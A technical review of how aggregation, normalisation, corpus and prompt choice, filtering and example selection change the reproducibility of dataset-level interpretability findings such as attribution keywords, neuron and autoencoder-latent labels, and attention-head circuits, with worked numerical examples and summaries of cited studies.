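# How aggregation, normalisation and sampling affect the reproducibility of dataset-level interpretability findings

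## What a dataset-level finding is and what it means to reproduce one

Interpretability research studies what neural networks learn and how they turn inputs into outputs. Some studies explain a single case, such as why a spam filter blocked a particular email. A dataset-level study scores parts of the network, or of its input, on many examples and combines the scores into one statement about all of them, such as "these words drive the spam class" or "these components do the subtraction". Someone who repeats the study may arrive at a different statement, and the reason depends on whether they changed the examples, the trained network, or the arithmetic that turns raw scores into the statement.

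### Three kinds of study

Suppose a classifier sorts web pages into recipes, news reports and forum threads, and a researcher wants to know which words it relies on. An attribution method gives each word on a page a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. "Oven" scores 0.4 on one recipe page, 0.2 on another and 0.3 on a third. The researcher averages these scores to get 0.3, does the same for every other word, and reports the words with the highest averages as the ones the classifier relies on to identify recipes.

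A common source of such credit shares is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced. The obvious measure of influence is the plain gradient, meaning how much the output moves when one nudges the input, and it fails wherever the network has levelled off. Their example is a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but at x = 2 the curve is flat, so the only input there is gets no credit. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information (a black image or, for text, a zero vector), moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

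attribution of x_j = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_j dα

The attributions on one input sum to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output on that input and the output on the baseline. If the classifier gives one page a recipe probability of 0.95, another 0.55 and the baseline 0.05, the word attributions sum to 0.90 on the first page and 0.50 on the second. A plain average therefore gives nearly twice as much weight to the page the classifier is more confident about.

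Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021) did a study of this kind in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, using the multilingual language model XLM-R to classify 38,760 web texts in eight registers, or genres. To get keywords from the attributions, they first summed the attributions for each token (a word or piece of a word), divided all token scores in a text by their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), and gave each word made of several tokens the highest of its tokens' scores. They then dropped the texts that the classifier got wrong, kept the top twenty words of each remaining text, and averaged the scores. They did all this 100 times, each time on a new random split of the data, and kept the words that appeared in more than 60 per cent of the runs. Another team could reasonably have done any of these steps differently.

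Another kind of study interprets a single neuron. A neuron's activation is a number that varies with the input. To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher can run 100,000 sentences through the network, sort them by the neuron's activation and read the top twenty. If nineteen of them mention rivers, the researcher labels it a river neuron. This label is based on only 0.02 per cent of the sentences and doesn't describe how the neuron responds to the rest. Researchers who used this method on BERT, an early language model, got different labels for the same neuron from different datasets.

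Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are a popular remedy, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how they work in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A small second network learns to rebuild a layer's activations h from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time: h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Each entry of z is a latent with its own activation on every input, and researchers label latents much as they label neurons. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a labelling procedure that stores each latent's 1,000 highest activations and draws fifteen of them at random as the basis for a description, so two runs may use different examples. For image models, according to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), the existing approach gives a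 second model the k most strongly activating images, and that model writes the label.

The last kind of study looks for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out some task. Its basic tool is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains with a pair of prompts. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one component's activations with the saved ones, and measures how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Both prompts are in English and ask where a landmark is, so patching a component that deals only with those shared features has no effect, and the method finds only components that handle the difference between the two landmarks.

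Suppose a researcher extends this to a dataset by patching each of a model's 144 attention heads (the components that move information between words) on 200 pairs of landmarks. She averages each head's effect over the pairs and counts every head with an average above 0.5 as part of the landmark circuit. The effect is usually a difference in logits, the model's raw scores for candidate next words. Exact patching gets slow because it needs a separate run of the model for every component or connection. Edge attribution patching, a widely used shortcut, uses gradients to estimate the effects of all connections at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass.

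### From scores to a pattern

All three studies follow the same course. Write s(u, i) for the score of unit u on example i, where the unit is whatever receives a score: a word, a neuron, a latent, a head, a connection. Then:

1. Normalisation rescales the scores so that they are comparable, for instance s′(u, i) = s(u, i) / c(i), with c(i) the L2 norm of all scores on example i.
2. An aggregation rule g turns the unit's scores on n examples into one number, A(u) = g(s′(u, 1), …, s′(u, n)).
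3. A selection rule turns those numbers into a list: every unit with A(u) above a threshold t, or the k units with the highest A(u).
4. The researcher states a pattern, a sentence about the whole dataset.

| | Recipe words | River neuron | Landmark circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit u | a word | a neuron | an attention head |
| Example i | a recipe page | a sentence | a pair of prompts |
| Score s(u, i) | attribution | activation | effect of patching |
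| Normalisation | division by the page's L2 norm | none | none |
| Aggregation rule | mean | share of the top twenty sentences on one topic | mean |
| Selection rule | fifteen highest words | share of at least 0.8 | mean effect above 0.5 |
| Pattern | "these words drive the recipe class" | "this neuron detects rivers" | "these heads recall where landmarks are" |

Real studies are less tidy than the table. Rönnqvist and colleagues, for example, selected words within each text before averaging, then selected again across runs.

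Adding up scores over examples also assumes that the unit is the same thing in every example. Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, make this a condition for summarising attributions over a dataset. In a brain scan, a given point always covers the same patch of cortex, so an average over scans is meaningful. In photographs of cats, the cat can be anywhere, so the average attribution of the top-left pixel doesn't show how the classifier recognises cats. Words and attention heads meet the condition within one trained network, but heads no longer meet it once a second network is included.

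The number A(u) is an estimate, and it helps to say of what. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, set this out for circuits. Behind the average effect on 200 pairs stands the expected effect over the whole population of pairs that the researcher has in mind:

μ(u) = E[s(u, i)], with i drawn from the population

The average over a finite dataset approximates μ(u), and the selection rule is applied to these approximations. Small errors in A(u) can therefore change the list substantially. Consistent with this, Méloux and colleagues found that circuits from resampled versions of one dataset often overlap only partly.

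Defining or reproducing a dataset-level finding requires stating the population. "Sentences of the form *The X is in*" and "English text" are different populations with different values of μ(u). Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results hold for the prompt distribution used and are not evidence about behaviour outside it. The choice of contrast is also part of the population. For example, swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in "… is the leader of" finds the components that distinguish the two politicians but misses those that only represent that the answer should be a country.

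Other aggregation rules have different targets. A median, for example, estimates the population median. A neuron's top twenty sentences don't estimate any fixed quantity. The top twenty of a million sentences are more extreme than the top twenty of 100,000, so a bigger corpus changes the target instead of estimating it more precisely. The top 0.02 per cent would at least be the same target for both.

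### Four ways to repeat a study

Researchers disagree about what "reproducibility" and "replicability" mean. According to *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023), the US National Academies use "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the original data and code, and "replicability" for consistent results across studies that collect new data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) first defined the two words the other way round and later swapped them. *Stability is Stable* (2023) followed the swap, using "replicability" for a mathematical property that its inventors had named "reproducibility". *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) quotes Drummond: "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them." *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language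 Processing* (2021) compared such definitions from six sources and judged them incompatible with each other.

That review also prints a two-by-two scheme that is more useful than most. With the same data and the same code, a result is reproducible; with different data and the same code, replicable; with the same data and different code, robust; with both different, generalisable. An interpretability study does not quite fit, since it has a trained network in addition to its data and code, and one can retrain the network while leaving both of those alone. In what follows, reproducibility is the umbrella word, and four narrower words cover the cases:

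- a rerun uses the same data, code and network;
- a replication uses new examples from the same population, or a new training run;
- a robustness check uses another reasonable analysis of the same material;
- a transfer test uses another model or another language.

Repeating an analysis often gives a different result, even when the team tries to keep everything the same. The 2021 review collected 513 pairs of original and repeated scores from such attempts in language-processing papers, and 77 pairs matched exactly. Of the other 436 repeated scores, 258 were worse than the original and 178 were better, and about a quarter of the differences exceeded 5 per cent. In interpretability, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), which tests detectors for interventions that succeed by the wrong route, reports that running the same code on a different graphics processor changed several results by up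 to 0.21 in AUROC, a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether a repeat counts as successful also depends on which output one compares. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), an automated evaluator repeated a circuit study on acronyms and got a circuit that overlapped with the original, which would pass as a success if one checked only the list of components. But the correlation that measured the circuit's quality was 0.72 in all three evaluation runs, compared with 0.66 in the original.

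A successful rerun is weak evidence in any case, since a script with a bug in it will reproduce the bug perfectly.

Replication comes closer to what readers want to know, but studies often mix two sources of variation, new examples and new training. In each of their 100 runs, Rönnqvist and colleagues reshuffled the data and also restarted the classifier's final layer from random values. Among their keywords for how-to pages, "how" and "recipe" were found in every run and "scenario" in 67 per cent of them; for spoken texts, no word passed the threshold. The 67 per cent figure is a reason to be cautious about "scenario", but it doesn't show whether the data split or the training caused the variation.

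A robustness check keeps the examples and the network fixed and changes the method of analysis. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the prompt can lead to different interpretations. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. If a researcher corrupts one head at a time in a working run, the answer doesn't change, because the other head still produces it. If the researcher instead starts from a corrupted run and restores one head at a time, restoring either head brings the answer back. Both procedures are standard, but a researcher using the first would find no important heads, while one using the second would find two. More prompts would not settle the disagreement, because corrupting a component tests whether it is necessary and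 restoring it tests whether it is sufficient.

Testing whether a finding transfers to another network requires deciding what would count as the same finding. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so "layer 3, head 1" has no counterpart in a second network, even one of the same design from another training run. Trott proposes five respects in which two networks might agree: components do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other components in similar ways, or occupy similar regions of the space of weights. He then compared nine training runs at each of four model sizes, looking for heads that attend to the preceding word. Strong attention of this kind emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in all four sizes,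 while the position of the heads varied a good deal more. A claim about when these heads emerge therefore transfers better across these networks than a claim about where they are.

### Measuring agreement

Four simple measures recur in this literature. Two describe how firm a single unit's score is and two compare whole results.

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. For example, if head P scores 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 on five examples, its mean is 1, its standard deviation (dividing by n) is 2, and its CV is 2. If head Q scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 on the same examples, its mean is 0.8 and its CV is about 0.08. Ranking by the mean makes P the more important head, even though it scores zero on four of the five examples. For independent examples, the relative standard error of the mean is CV/√n, so a unit with a CV of 1 still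 has a relative standard error of about 10 per cent after 100 examples. The CV can mislead when scores can be negative, because a head with large positive and large negative scores may have a mean near zero and therefore a very large CV.

The bootstrap repeats the analysis on datasets of the original size, drawn with replacement from the original examples. Some examples appear more than once and others are left out. With five examples, the chance that a given one is left out is (4/5)⁵, or 33 per cent; in large datasets it is about 37 per cent. When the fifth example is left out, P's mean falls to 0 and Q scores higher. Otherwise P scores higher, because its mean is at least 1 and Q's can never exceed 0.9. So P beats Q in two thirds of the bootstrap datasets, which is a much weaker claim than "P scores higher than Q". The bootstrap cannot supply examples that nobody collected, so if all the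 original landmarks are European, those in every bootstrap dataset will be too.

The Jaccard index of two selected sets is the number of units in both divided by the number in either. Two lists of ten heads that share six have an index of 6/14, or 0.43, which is lower than the 60% of each list that is shared. The index expected by chance depends on the size of the lists. Two random picks of ten heads out of 144 give about 0.04 on average, while two random picks of 72 share 36 heads on average and give about 0.33. An index of 0.33 is therefore well above chance for lists of ten, but no better than chance for lists of 72.

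Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of all the units. With no ties, and with d the difference between a unit's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

It runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Here are ten heads in two invented studies, with ranks in brackets:

| Head | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 (1) | 0.49 (3) |
| B | 0.51 (2) | 0.48 (4) |
| C | 0.49 (3) | 0.52 (1) |
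| D | 0.48 (4) | 0.51 (2) |
| E to J | 0.30 down to 0.02 (5 to 10) | the same |

Four heads move by two ranks each, so Σd² = 16 and ρ = 1 − 96/990 = 0.90. No score changes by more than 0.03. Most people would call this a good replication, but with a threshold of 0.50, Study 1 selects A and B, Study 2 selects C and D, and the Jaccard index is 0. If we add 134 heads that keep their order at the bottom of both lists, ρ rises above 0.9999, but the two circuits still have no head in common. If we lower the threshold to 0.40, both studies select A, B, C and D, and the Jaccard index is 1.

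A threshold can also select the same heads when their rankings differ considerably. If Study 2 had reversed the order within A to D and within E to J, the threshold of 0.40 would still have returned the same four heads, but the rank correlation would have been only 0.45.

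## Choosing the corpus, the prompts and the examples

A neuron that seems to respond to rivers in Wikipedia text may seem to respond to something else in a corpus of novels. Before computing any scores, a researcher has to decide which population the finding is about, where to get examples, which examples to keep and which to read closely.

Researchers often don't state their first decision, which is what text to sample from. Nobody has a list of all English sentences, so studies of "English text" use whatever corpus is available. Studies that fill slots in a template can sample at random from every possible filling, but the error bar then applies only to that template. A broader claim needs evidence that the result holds when the corpus or template changes.

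### One neuron, several corpora

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the standard warning about corpora in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT-base on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence they took one vector of 768 numbers from the final layer, which gave each of the 768 neurons one activation per sentence.

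On the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most strongly to sentences asking what a song means. On the question-answering passages, its top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as the start of talks about a football stadium. In the novels, its top sentences described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. A researcher who used only one of these corpora would have found a convincing label for the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

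To see how common this was, the team had pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences and note any shared pattern. Each set contained the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, the ten that most activated a random direction (a randomly weighted sum of all 768 neurons), or ten random sentences from a corpus. The annotators knew the corpus but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

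| Sentences in the set | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Across the four corpora, each annotated neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

The random directions are the most important part of the design. There is no particular reason for a random mixture of neurons to stand for a concept, yet its top sentences showed patterns just as often as a neuron's did. Finding a pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is special. With only the random sentences for comparison, the gap between 80 per cent and 14 per cent would have looked like strong evidence that neurons stand for concepts. Because the samples are small, the study could have missed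 a real difference between neurons and random directions of up to about twenty percentage points, but not one as large as the gap between 80 and 14.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the patterns by distinguishing three ways in which a model can represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction. Wherever one starts among the sentence vectors, moving that way leads to more sentences with the concept.
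- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but it works only in the region where one corpus lies.
- A local concept is just a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which the concept becomes more common.

The four corpora lie in different regions, and a simple linear classifier could tell most of them apart. Within a region, neighbouring sentences tend to be about similar things, so the sentences furthest along any direction through it are often neighbours that share a topic, whatever the direction represents. The direct evidence for this last claim is modest. On a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a direction's top sentences resemble their own nearest neighbours, directions with a pattern averaged 0.026 and directions without one averaged 0.010.

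A further test used the whole range of activations. For each neuron, the team sorted a corpus into fifths by activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each fifth. Within a single corpus, the count rose or fell steadily for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–token pairs, but only 1.9 per cent did so in all four corpora. That 1.9 per cent is still far more than chance, since random orderings would give 1.7 per cent in one corpus and about one in 13 million in four independent ones. So BERT does have some global directions, but most trends found in one corpus don't hold in all the others. The tokens with the most consistent trends included a quotation mark, "can" and "is".

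Outliers made the illusion worse, but removing them did not eliminate it. One Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric was among the top ten sentences for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1 per cent of Quora sentences filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places. The number of patterns annotators found per direction also varied widely, from 0.56 for one person to 1.6 for another.

The choice of corpus also matters for sparse-autoencoder latents, which many researchers now label instead of neurons. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, had one language model describe about 250 latents and another score how well each description predicts the latent's activations. They did this on the Pile and C4 (both general text), Wikipedia and computer code. For the smaller of their two models, Pythia-160M, the mean of one such score stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across the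 four corpora, but the ten best-described latents on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped no more than chance would predict.

A latent may score differently on code because it is specific to one kind of text. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this explanation for dissimilar corpora, but it is a poor explanation for differences between the Pile and C4. When they drew new examples from the same corpus, the top ten again agreed at about the chance rate or below on three of their four metrics. Researchers should therefore check that two draws from one corpus agree before they interpret a difference between corpora as specialisation.

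### New prompts and new templates

Studies of circuits mostly use templates. To study subject–verb agreement, for example, a researcher fills "The [noun] from the [nouns]" with different words and looks for the connections that make the model prefer a singular or a plural verb. Méloux and colleagues found that either resampling or rephrasing the prompts changes the circuits. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) later studied the two effects separately in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* and reached quite different conclusions about them.

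For resampling, they took about 10,000 prompts per task and drew four subsets of 1,000 without replacement. They found a circuit on each subset, one template at a time, and computed the Jaccard index for all six pairs of circuits. They tested two sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia on subject–verb agreement, indirect object identification ("Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary), and completing a date range with a later year.

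They compared two ways of scoring a connection. The existing one, EAP-IG, refines edge attribution patching by moving the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K small steps. Write a_k for the connection's activation at step k and g_k for the gradient of the output with respect to it. Then:

EAP-IG score = (a_K − a_0) × (1/K) Σ g_k

CEAP score = Σ g_k × (a_{k+1} − a_k)

EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the activation's total change, while conductance-based EAP (CEAP) multiplies the gradient at each step by the change at that step. The difference matters when an activation changes most while the output isn't responding to it. Wu and colleagues constructed an example in which an activation changes by 1/3, then by 1, then by 1/3 over the three thirds of the path. The output changes by the same amount as the activation in the first and last thirds and doesn't respond in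 the middle, so the true contribution is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. CEAP gives this value, but EAP-IG multiplies an average gradient of 2/3 by a total change of 5/3 and gives about 1.11. A second component that truly contributes 1 scores 1 under both methods, so EAP-IG ranks the two in the wrong order.

Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always gets this order right when the output is a sum of separate branches. Real networks are more complicated, so the case for CEAP also depends on experiments. In the experiments, CEAP's circuits overlapped across the four subsets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. The two methods' circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, and neither was consistently better. Some of the instability that seemed to come from having too few prompts was therefore noise from the scoring method.

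Rephrasing the prompts, by contrast, changed the circuits. The team mixed 1,000 agreement prompts from many templates and found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two clear groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

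A circuit found on one prompt can fail on another, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use circuits to control a model. Wu and colleagues took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to "The teachers the parent", another agreement prompt. On the second prompt, the correct verb form was more probable than the wrong one by 0.12 in the full model, but less probable by 0.22 with the first prompt's circuit. The two prompts' circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.13.

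They conclude that a single circuit for a whole task may not exist, or may be impossible to find, because averaging over more prompts doesn't help if the prompts use different circuits, and a task can be expressed in endlessly many templates. The number of templates doesn't seem enough to support this conclusion, since they could still fall into a handful of groups, as the agreement templates did in GPT-2 small. The paper acknowledges that there is no principled way to tell in advance which templates belong together.

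Overlap between templates is not always near zero, either. In models trained on code, Wu and colleagues compared the circuits found with different templates for closing a quotation mark or continuing an if-statement. Circuits with about 5 per cent of all connections had an average Jaccard index between 0.21 and 0.45, compared with about 0.03 by chance. Some of these models had most of their weights set to zero during training, which shrinks circuits and might have led different templates to the same circuit. Overlap between templates rose as the weights became sparser, but so did overlap between different tasks, so the sparser models may just be reusing a few components for everything.

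Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. The phrase "the circuit for this task" would then be coherent by definition, and researchers would have to describe the set of prompts.

### Grouping before averaging

Averaging effects over a dataset can misrepresent the circuits a model uses. Suppose the model relies on connections a and b for half the prompts and on c and d for the other half, each with an effect of 1. All four connections then average 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 selects all four, although the model never uses all four on the same prompt. A threshold of 0.6 selects none. If the model relies on c and d for only a tenth of the prompts, their average is 0.1, and the reported circuit is likely to omit them.

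Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, produced this situation on purpose by mixing prompts from two tasks. In one pair, the tasks were addition and entity binding, which asks the model to recall which object a text placed in which box. They judged circuits by faithfulness, the share of the model's normal response that remains when only the circuit's connections can respond to the prompt. A score of 1 matches the full model and 0 means that nothing remains, though scores can fall outside this range. Here are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

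| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit in the last row passes the usual test on both tasks, but its connections suggest that the model doesn't use one mechanism for both. Of those connections, 15 per cent came only from the addition circuit, 55 per cent only from the entity-binding circuit, 28 per cent from both and 2 per cent from neither. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is one mechanism. Mixing doesn't always produce a circuit that passes on both tasks. With plain edge attribution patching, the mixed circuit for the same pair scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding, so it largely missed entity binding.

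Variation within a task is a more pressing problem than mixing addition with entity binding, which nobody would do by accident. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of names, and found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts. They then tested 136 pairs of variants across three models, counting a transfer as failed only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded what resampling the test prompts would produce. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. For example, on prompts about the eighth object in a list, the Qwen2.5-7B circuit found from such prompts scored 0.93, while the one found from prompts about the first object scored 0.27.

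The 86 one-way pairs are hard to interpret, since one mechanism may include the other. The 7 two-way failures, about 5 per cent of the pairs, are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Overlap between the circuits adds little evidence. Its median was 0.45 for the two-way failures and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, but even two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant reached only 0.58.

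Their remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, sorts the prompts into groups before averaging and then finds one circuit per group. The version they tested lists the connections that carry 99 per cent of each prompt's total attribution, compresses each list to twenty numbers and clusters the results. On a GPT-2 dataset that mixed two tasks, it produced seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. For the seven pairs of variants with two-way failures, it also put most prompts from different variants into different groups.

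Grouping the prompts leaves fewer for each average. The datasets had 1,000 prompts, of which 600 were used to find circuits, so seven groups would average 86 prompts each. If the prompts in a group varied as much as the whole dataset, the standard error of each group's average would be about 2.6 times that of the average over all 600. Good grouping should reduce that variation, but arbitrary grouping would not.

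Grouping the prompts also gives the analyst more choices, including how to represent a prompt, which clustering algorithm to use and how many groups to make. For the mixtures within a task, the automatic rule produced too many groups, so Rai and colleagues set the number to the known count of variants. A researcher with an unlabelled dataset would not have that count. As a baseline, they split the prompts at random. In the seven clearest cases, the grouped circuits showed a clean division between variants four times and a weaker one once, while random splits showed a division twice. For the other pairs, grouping was not consistently better than random splitting. So far, grouping can suggest candidates for separate mechanisms, which then need testing on new prompts.

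### Keeping only the correct answers

Many studies discard examples that the model gets wrong, as Rönnqvist and colleagues did with misclassified web texts. This is reasonable because researchers can't learn how a model recalls a fact by studying prompts where it fails to recall it. But the findings then apply only to cases where the model is right, and it can be right for several reasons. If it knows the answers to 60 of 100 two-choice questions and guesses the rest, it will get about 80 right, and about a quarter of the examples that pass the filter will be lucky guesses.

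Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, found a similar mixture in a well-known dataset. Meng and colleagues had used 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly to argue that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts. Saynova and colleagues judged that for 510 of these prompts the model probably relied on shortcuts, such as inferring that someone with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden. For 365, the subject was so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact.

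They then built separate datasets for exact recall, shortcuts, guesses and ordinary text. An answer counted as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the question. They used views of the subject's Wikipedia page to estimate whether the model had memorised a fact. The middle-layer result held for exact recall. For guesses and shortcuts, late feed-forward blocks at the last word of the prompt were critical. Averaging over all correct answers would have blended the two results.

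Sorting examples this carefully has drawbacks. The datasets differ between models, because models recall different facts and use different shortcuts, so differences in results between two models may come partly from the prompts. Prompt counts can also overstate the amount of independent evidence. The exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL has 1,322 prompts but only 191 distinct facts, each phrased in several ways, so an error bar that treats the prompts as independent will be too narrow.

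Filters can also remove whole models. Rai and colleagues studied a task only in models that performed it reasonably well. GPT-2 solved none of their addition problems and Qwen2.5 solved 29 per cent of the two-number sums, so all of their addition results come from Llama.

Wu and colleagues give a reason to keep prompts on which a circuit performs badly. Faithfulness is the circuit's response divided by the full model's response, which is close to zero on some prompts. On those prompts, the score can be terrible even if the absolute gap between the two responses is small. In one template, most prompts had low error, but one had an error of 20 on a scale where 0 is perfect. Dropping such prompts would limit the result to prompts on which the model responds strongly. Wu and colleagues prefer to add up the responses over all prompts and then divide once.

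### Top examples or the whole range

The last decision is which examples to read when labelling a neuron or latent. Most descriptions start with the examples that activate it most strongly. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) takes examples from the public database Neuronpedia, ranks them by peak activation, removes duplicates and keeps up to twelve. *Circuit Insights* mentions earlier work suggesting that using more than five to ten top examples adds little.

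How much top examples improve a neuron's description depends on how the description is graded. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared descriptions from five of a neuron's top twenty examples with descriptions from five random ones, for 800 neurons of each of three kinds. The descriptions from top examples predicted activations better, scoring 0.160 against 0.140 for visual neurons, 0.240 against 0.149 for text neurons and 0.235 against 0.175 for neurons that respond to both. But the test examples also came from each neuron's top twenty, so the comparison doesn't show which descriptions work better on the rest of the data.

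*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists several objections to top examples, including that a biased dataset can mislead even if its examples are real, and that arbitrary directions often yield plausible explanations too. Both objections fit what happened with BERT. Top examples support a claim like "the sentences in this corpus that activate the neuron most are about rivers", but not "this neuron detects rivers", because that claim also covers weaker activations and river sentences that leave the neuron inactive.

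Sampling across the activation range takes more work, but not a prohibitive amount. Suppose the river neuron is active on 10,000 of 100,000 sentences. A researcher sorts these 10,000 by activation into five bands of equal size, reads twenty random sentences from each, and finds rivers in 18, 9, 4, 2 and 1 of them, from the strongest band to the weakest. The total is 34 out of 100, so about a third of the sentences that activate the neuron mention rivers, even though nineteen of its top twenty do. Checking a sample of the other 90,000 sentences for rivers would show roughly how many river sentences the neuron is inactive on.

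A less demanding option is to show the labeller weakly activating examples next to the top ones. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of image features, includes a prompt of this kind, in which the labeller has to name the visual property that distinguishes the two sets. The comparison helps rule out properties that are merely common in the dataset, since these will appear in both sets.

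Even a perfect sample would show only which inputs coincide with a high activation. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, many of the problems with top examples come from this lack of causal evidence. Another prompt in *From Activation to Intervention* provides some causal evidence by including two reconstructions of each image, one with the feature's activation turned down and one with it turned up. The labeller has to find a property that fits both the original images and the change between the reconstructions.

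## Putting scores from different examples on one scale

After choosing the examples, a researcher runs an attribution method on them. BERT-base represents each token as 768 numbers, so a gradient-based method produces 15,360 scores for a 20-token sentence. The researcher has to reduce these to one score per token, and often to one per word or phrase. Even then, the scores in one sentence may be ten times as large as those in another, and the researcher has to decide whether to keep that difference when combining scores across the dataset.

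### From embedding dimensions to tokens

The usual ways to turn a token's 768 scores into one are to add them up, average them or take their L2 norm. These methods can rank tokens differently. Suppose tokens have only three dimensions, and "refund" scores 3, −2.9 and 0.1 while "delay" scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The sum is 0.2 for "refund" and 1.2 for "delay", so "delay" ranks first by a factor of six. The L2 norms are 4.17 and 0.71, which puts "refund" first by about the same factor.

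The sum keeps the sign, so it shows whether a token raises or lowers the output. With integrated gradients, the summed token scores still add up to the change in the output. But large positive and negative scores can cancel out in the sum. The mean is the sum divided by the number of dimensions, so it ranks tokens in the same order but gives smaller scores in a model with more dimensions. Large scores don't cancel in the L2 norm, but it is never negative, so a token that counts strongly against a class can look the same as one that counts strongly for it.

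Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured how much this choice matters in natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English pairs, with three random seeds each. They then gave the models the same test pairs in English, Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. A good attribution method, they reasoned, should give similar scores to corresponding words in a sentence and its translation. They matched the words with alignment software and added up the scores where one English word had several counterparts, so the score for "8pm" had to match the total for the German "20 Uhr". Here are the average rank correlations between English and translated scores for four methods:

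| Method | Mean over dimensions | L2 norm over dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Saliency | 0.57 | 0.57 |

With the mean, gradient × input looks useless and saliency looks like the best of the four methods, but with the L2 norm, gradient × input ranks first. A comparison of attribution methods that used only one of these settings, and didn't report which, could have reached either conclusion.

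Saliency is the exception because it takes the absolute value of each gradient before the gradients are averaged, so positive and negative values can't cancel. Comparing it with guided backpropagation shows how much the signs matter. Guided backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only in how it treats ReLU units. These two models use a smoother function instead, so it probably returned the ordinary gradient, which would explain why its L2 results are identical to saliency's in every test in the paper. If so, the 0.00 and the 0.57 in the middle column are averages of the same gradients, with and without their signs respectively.

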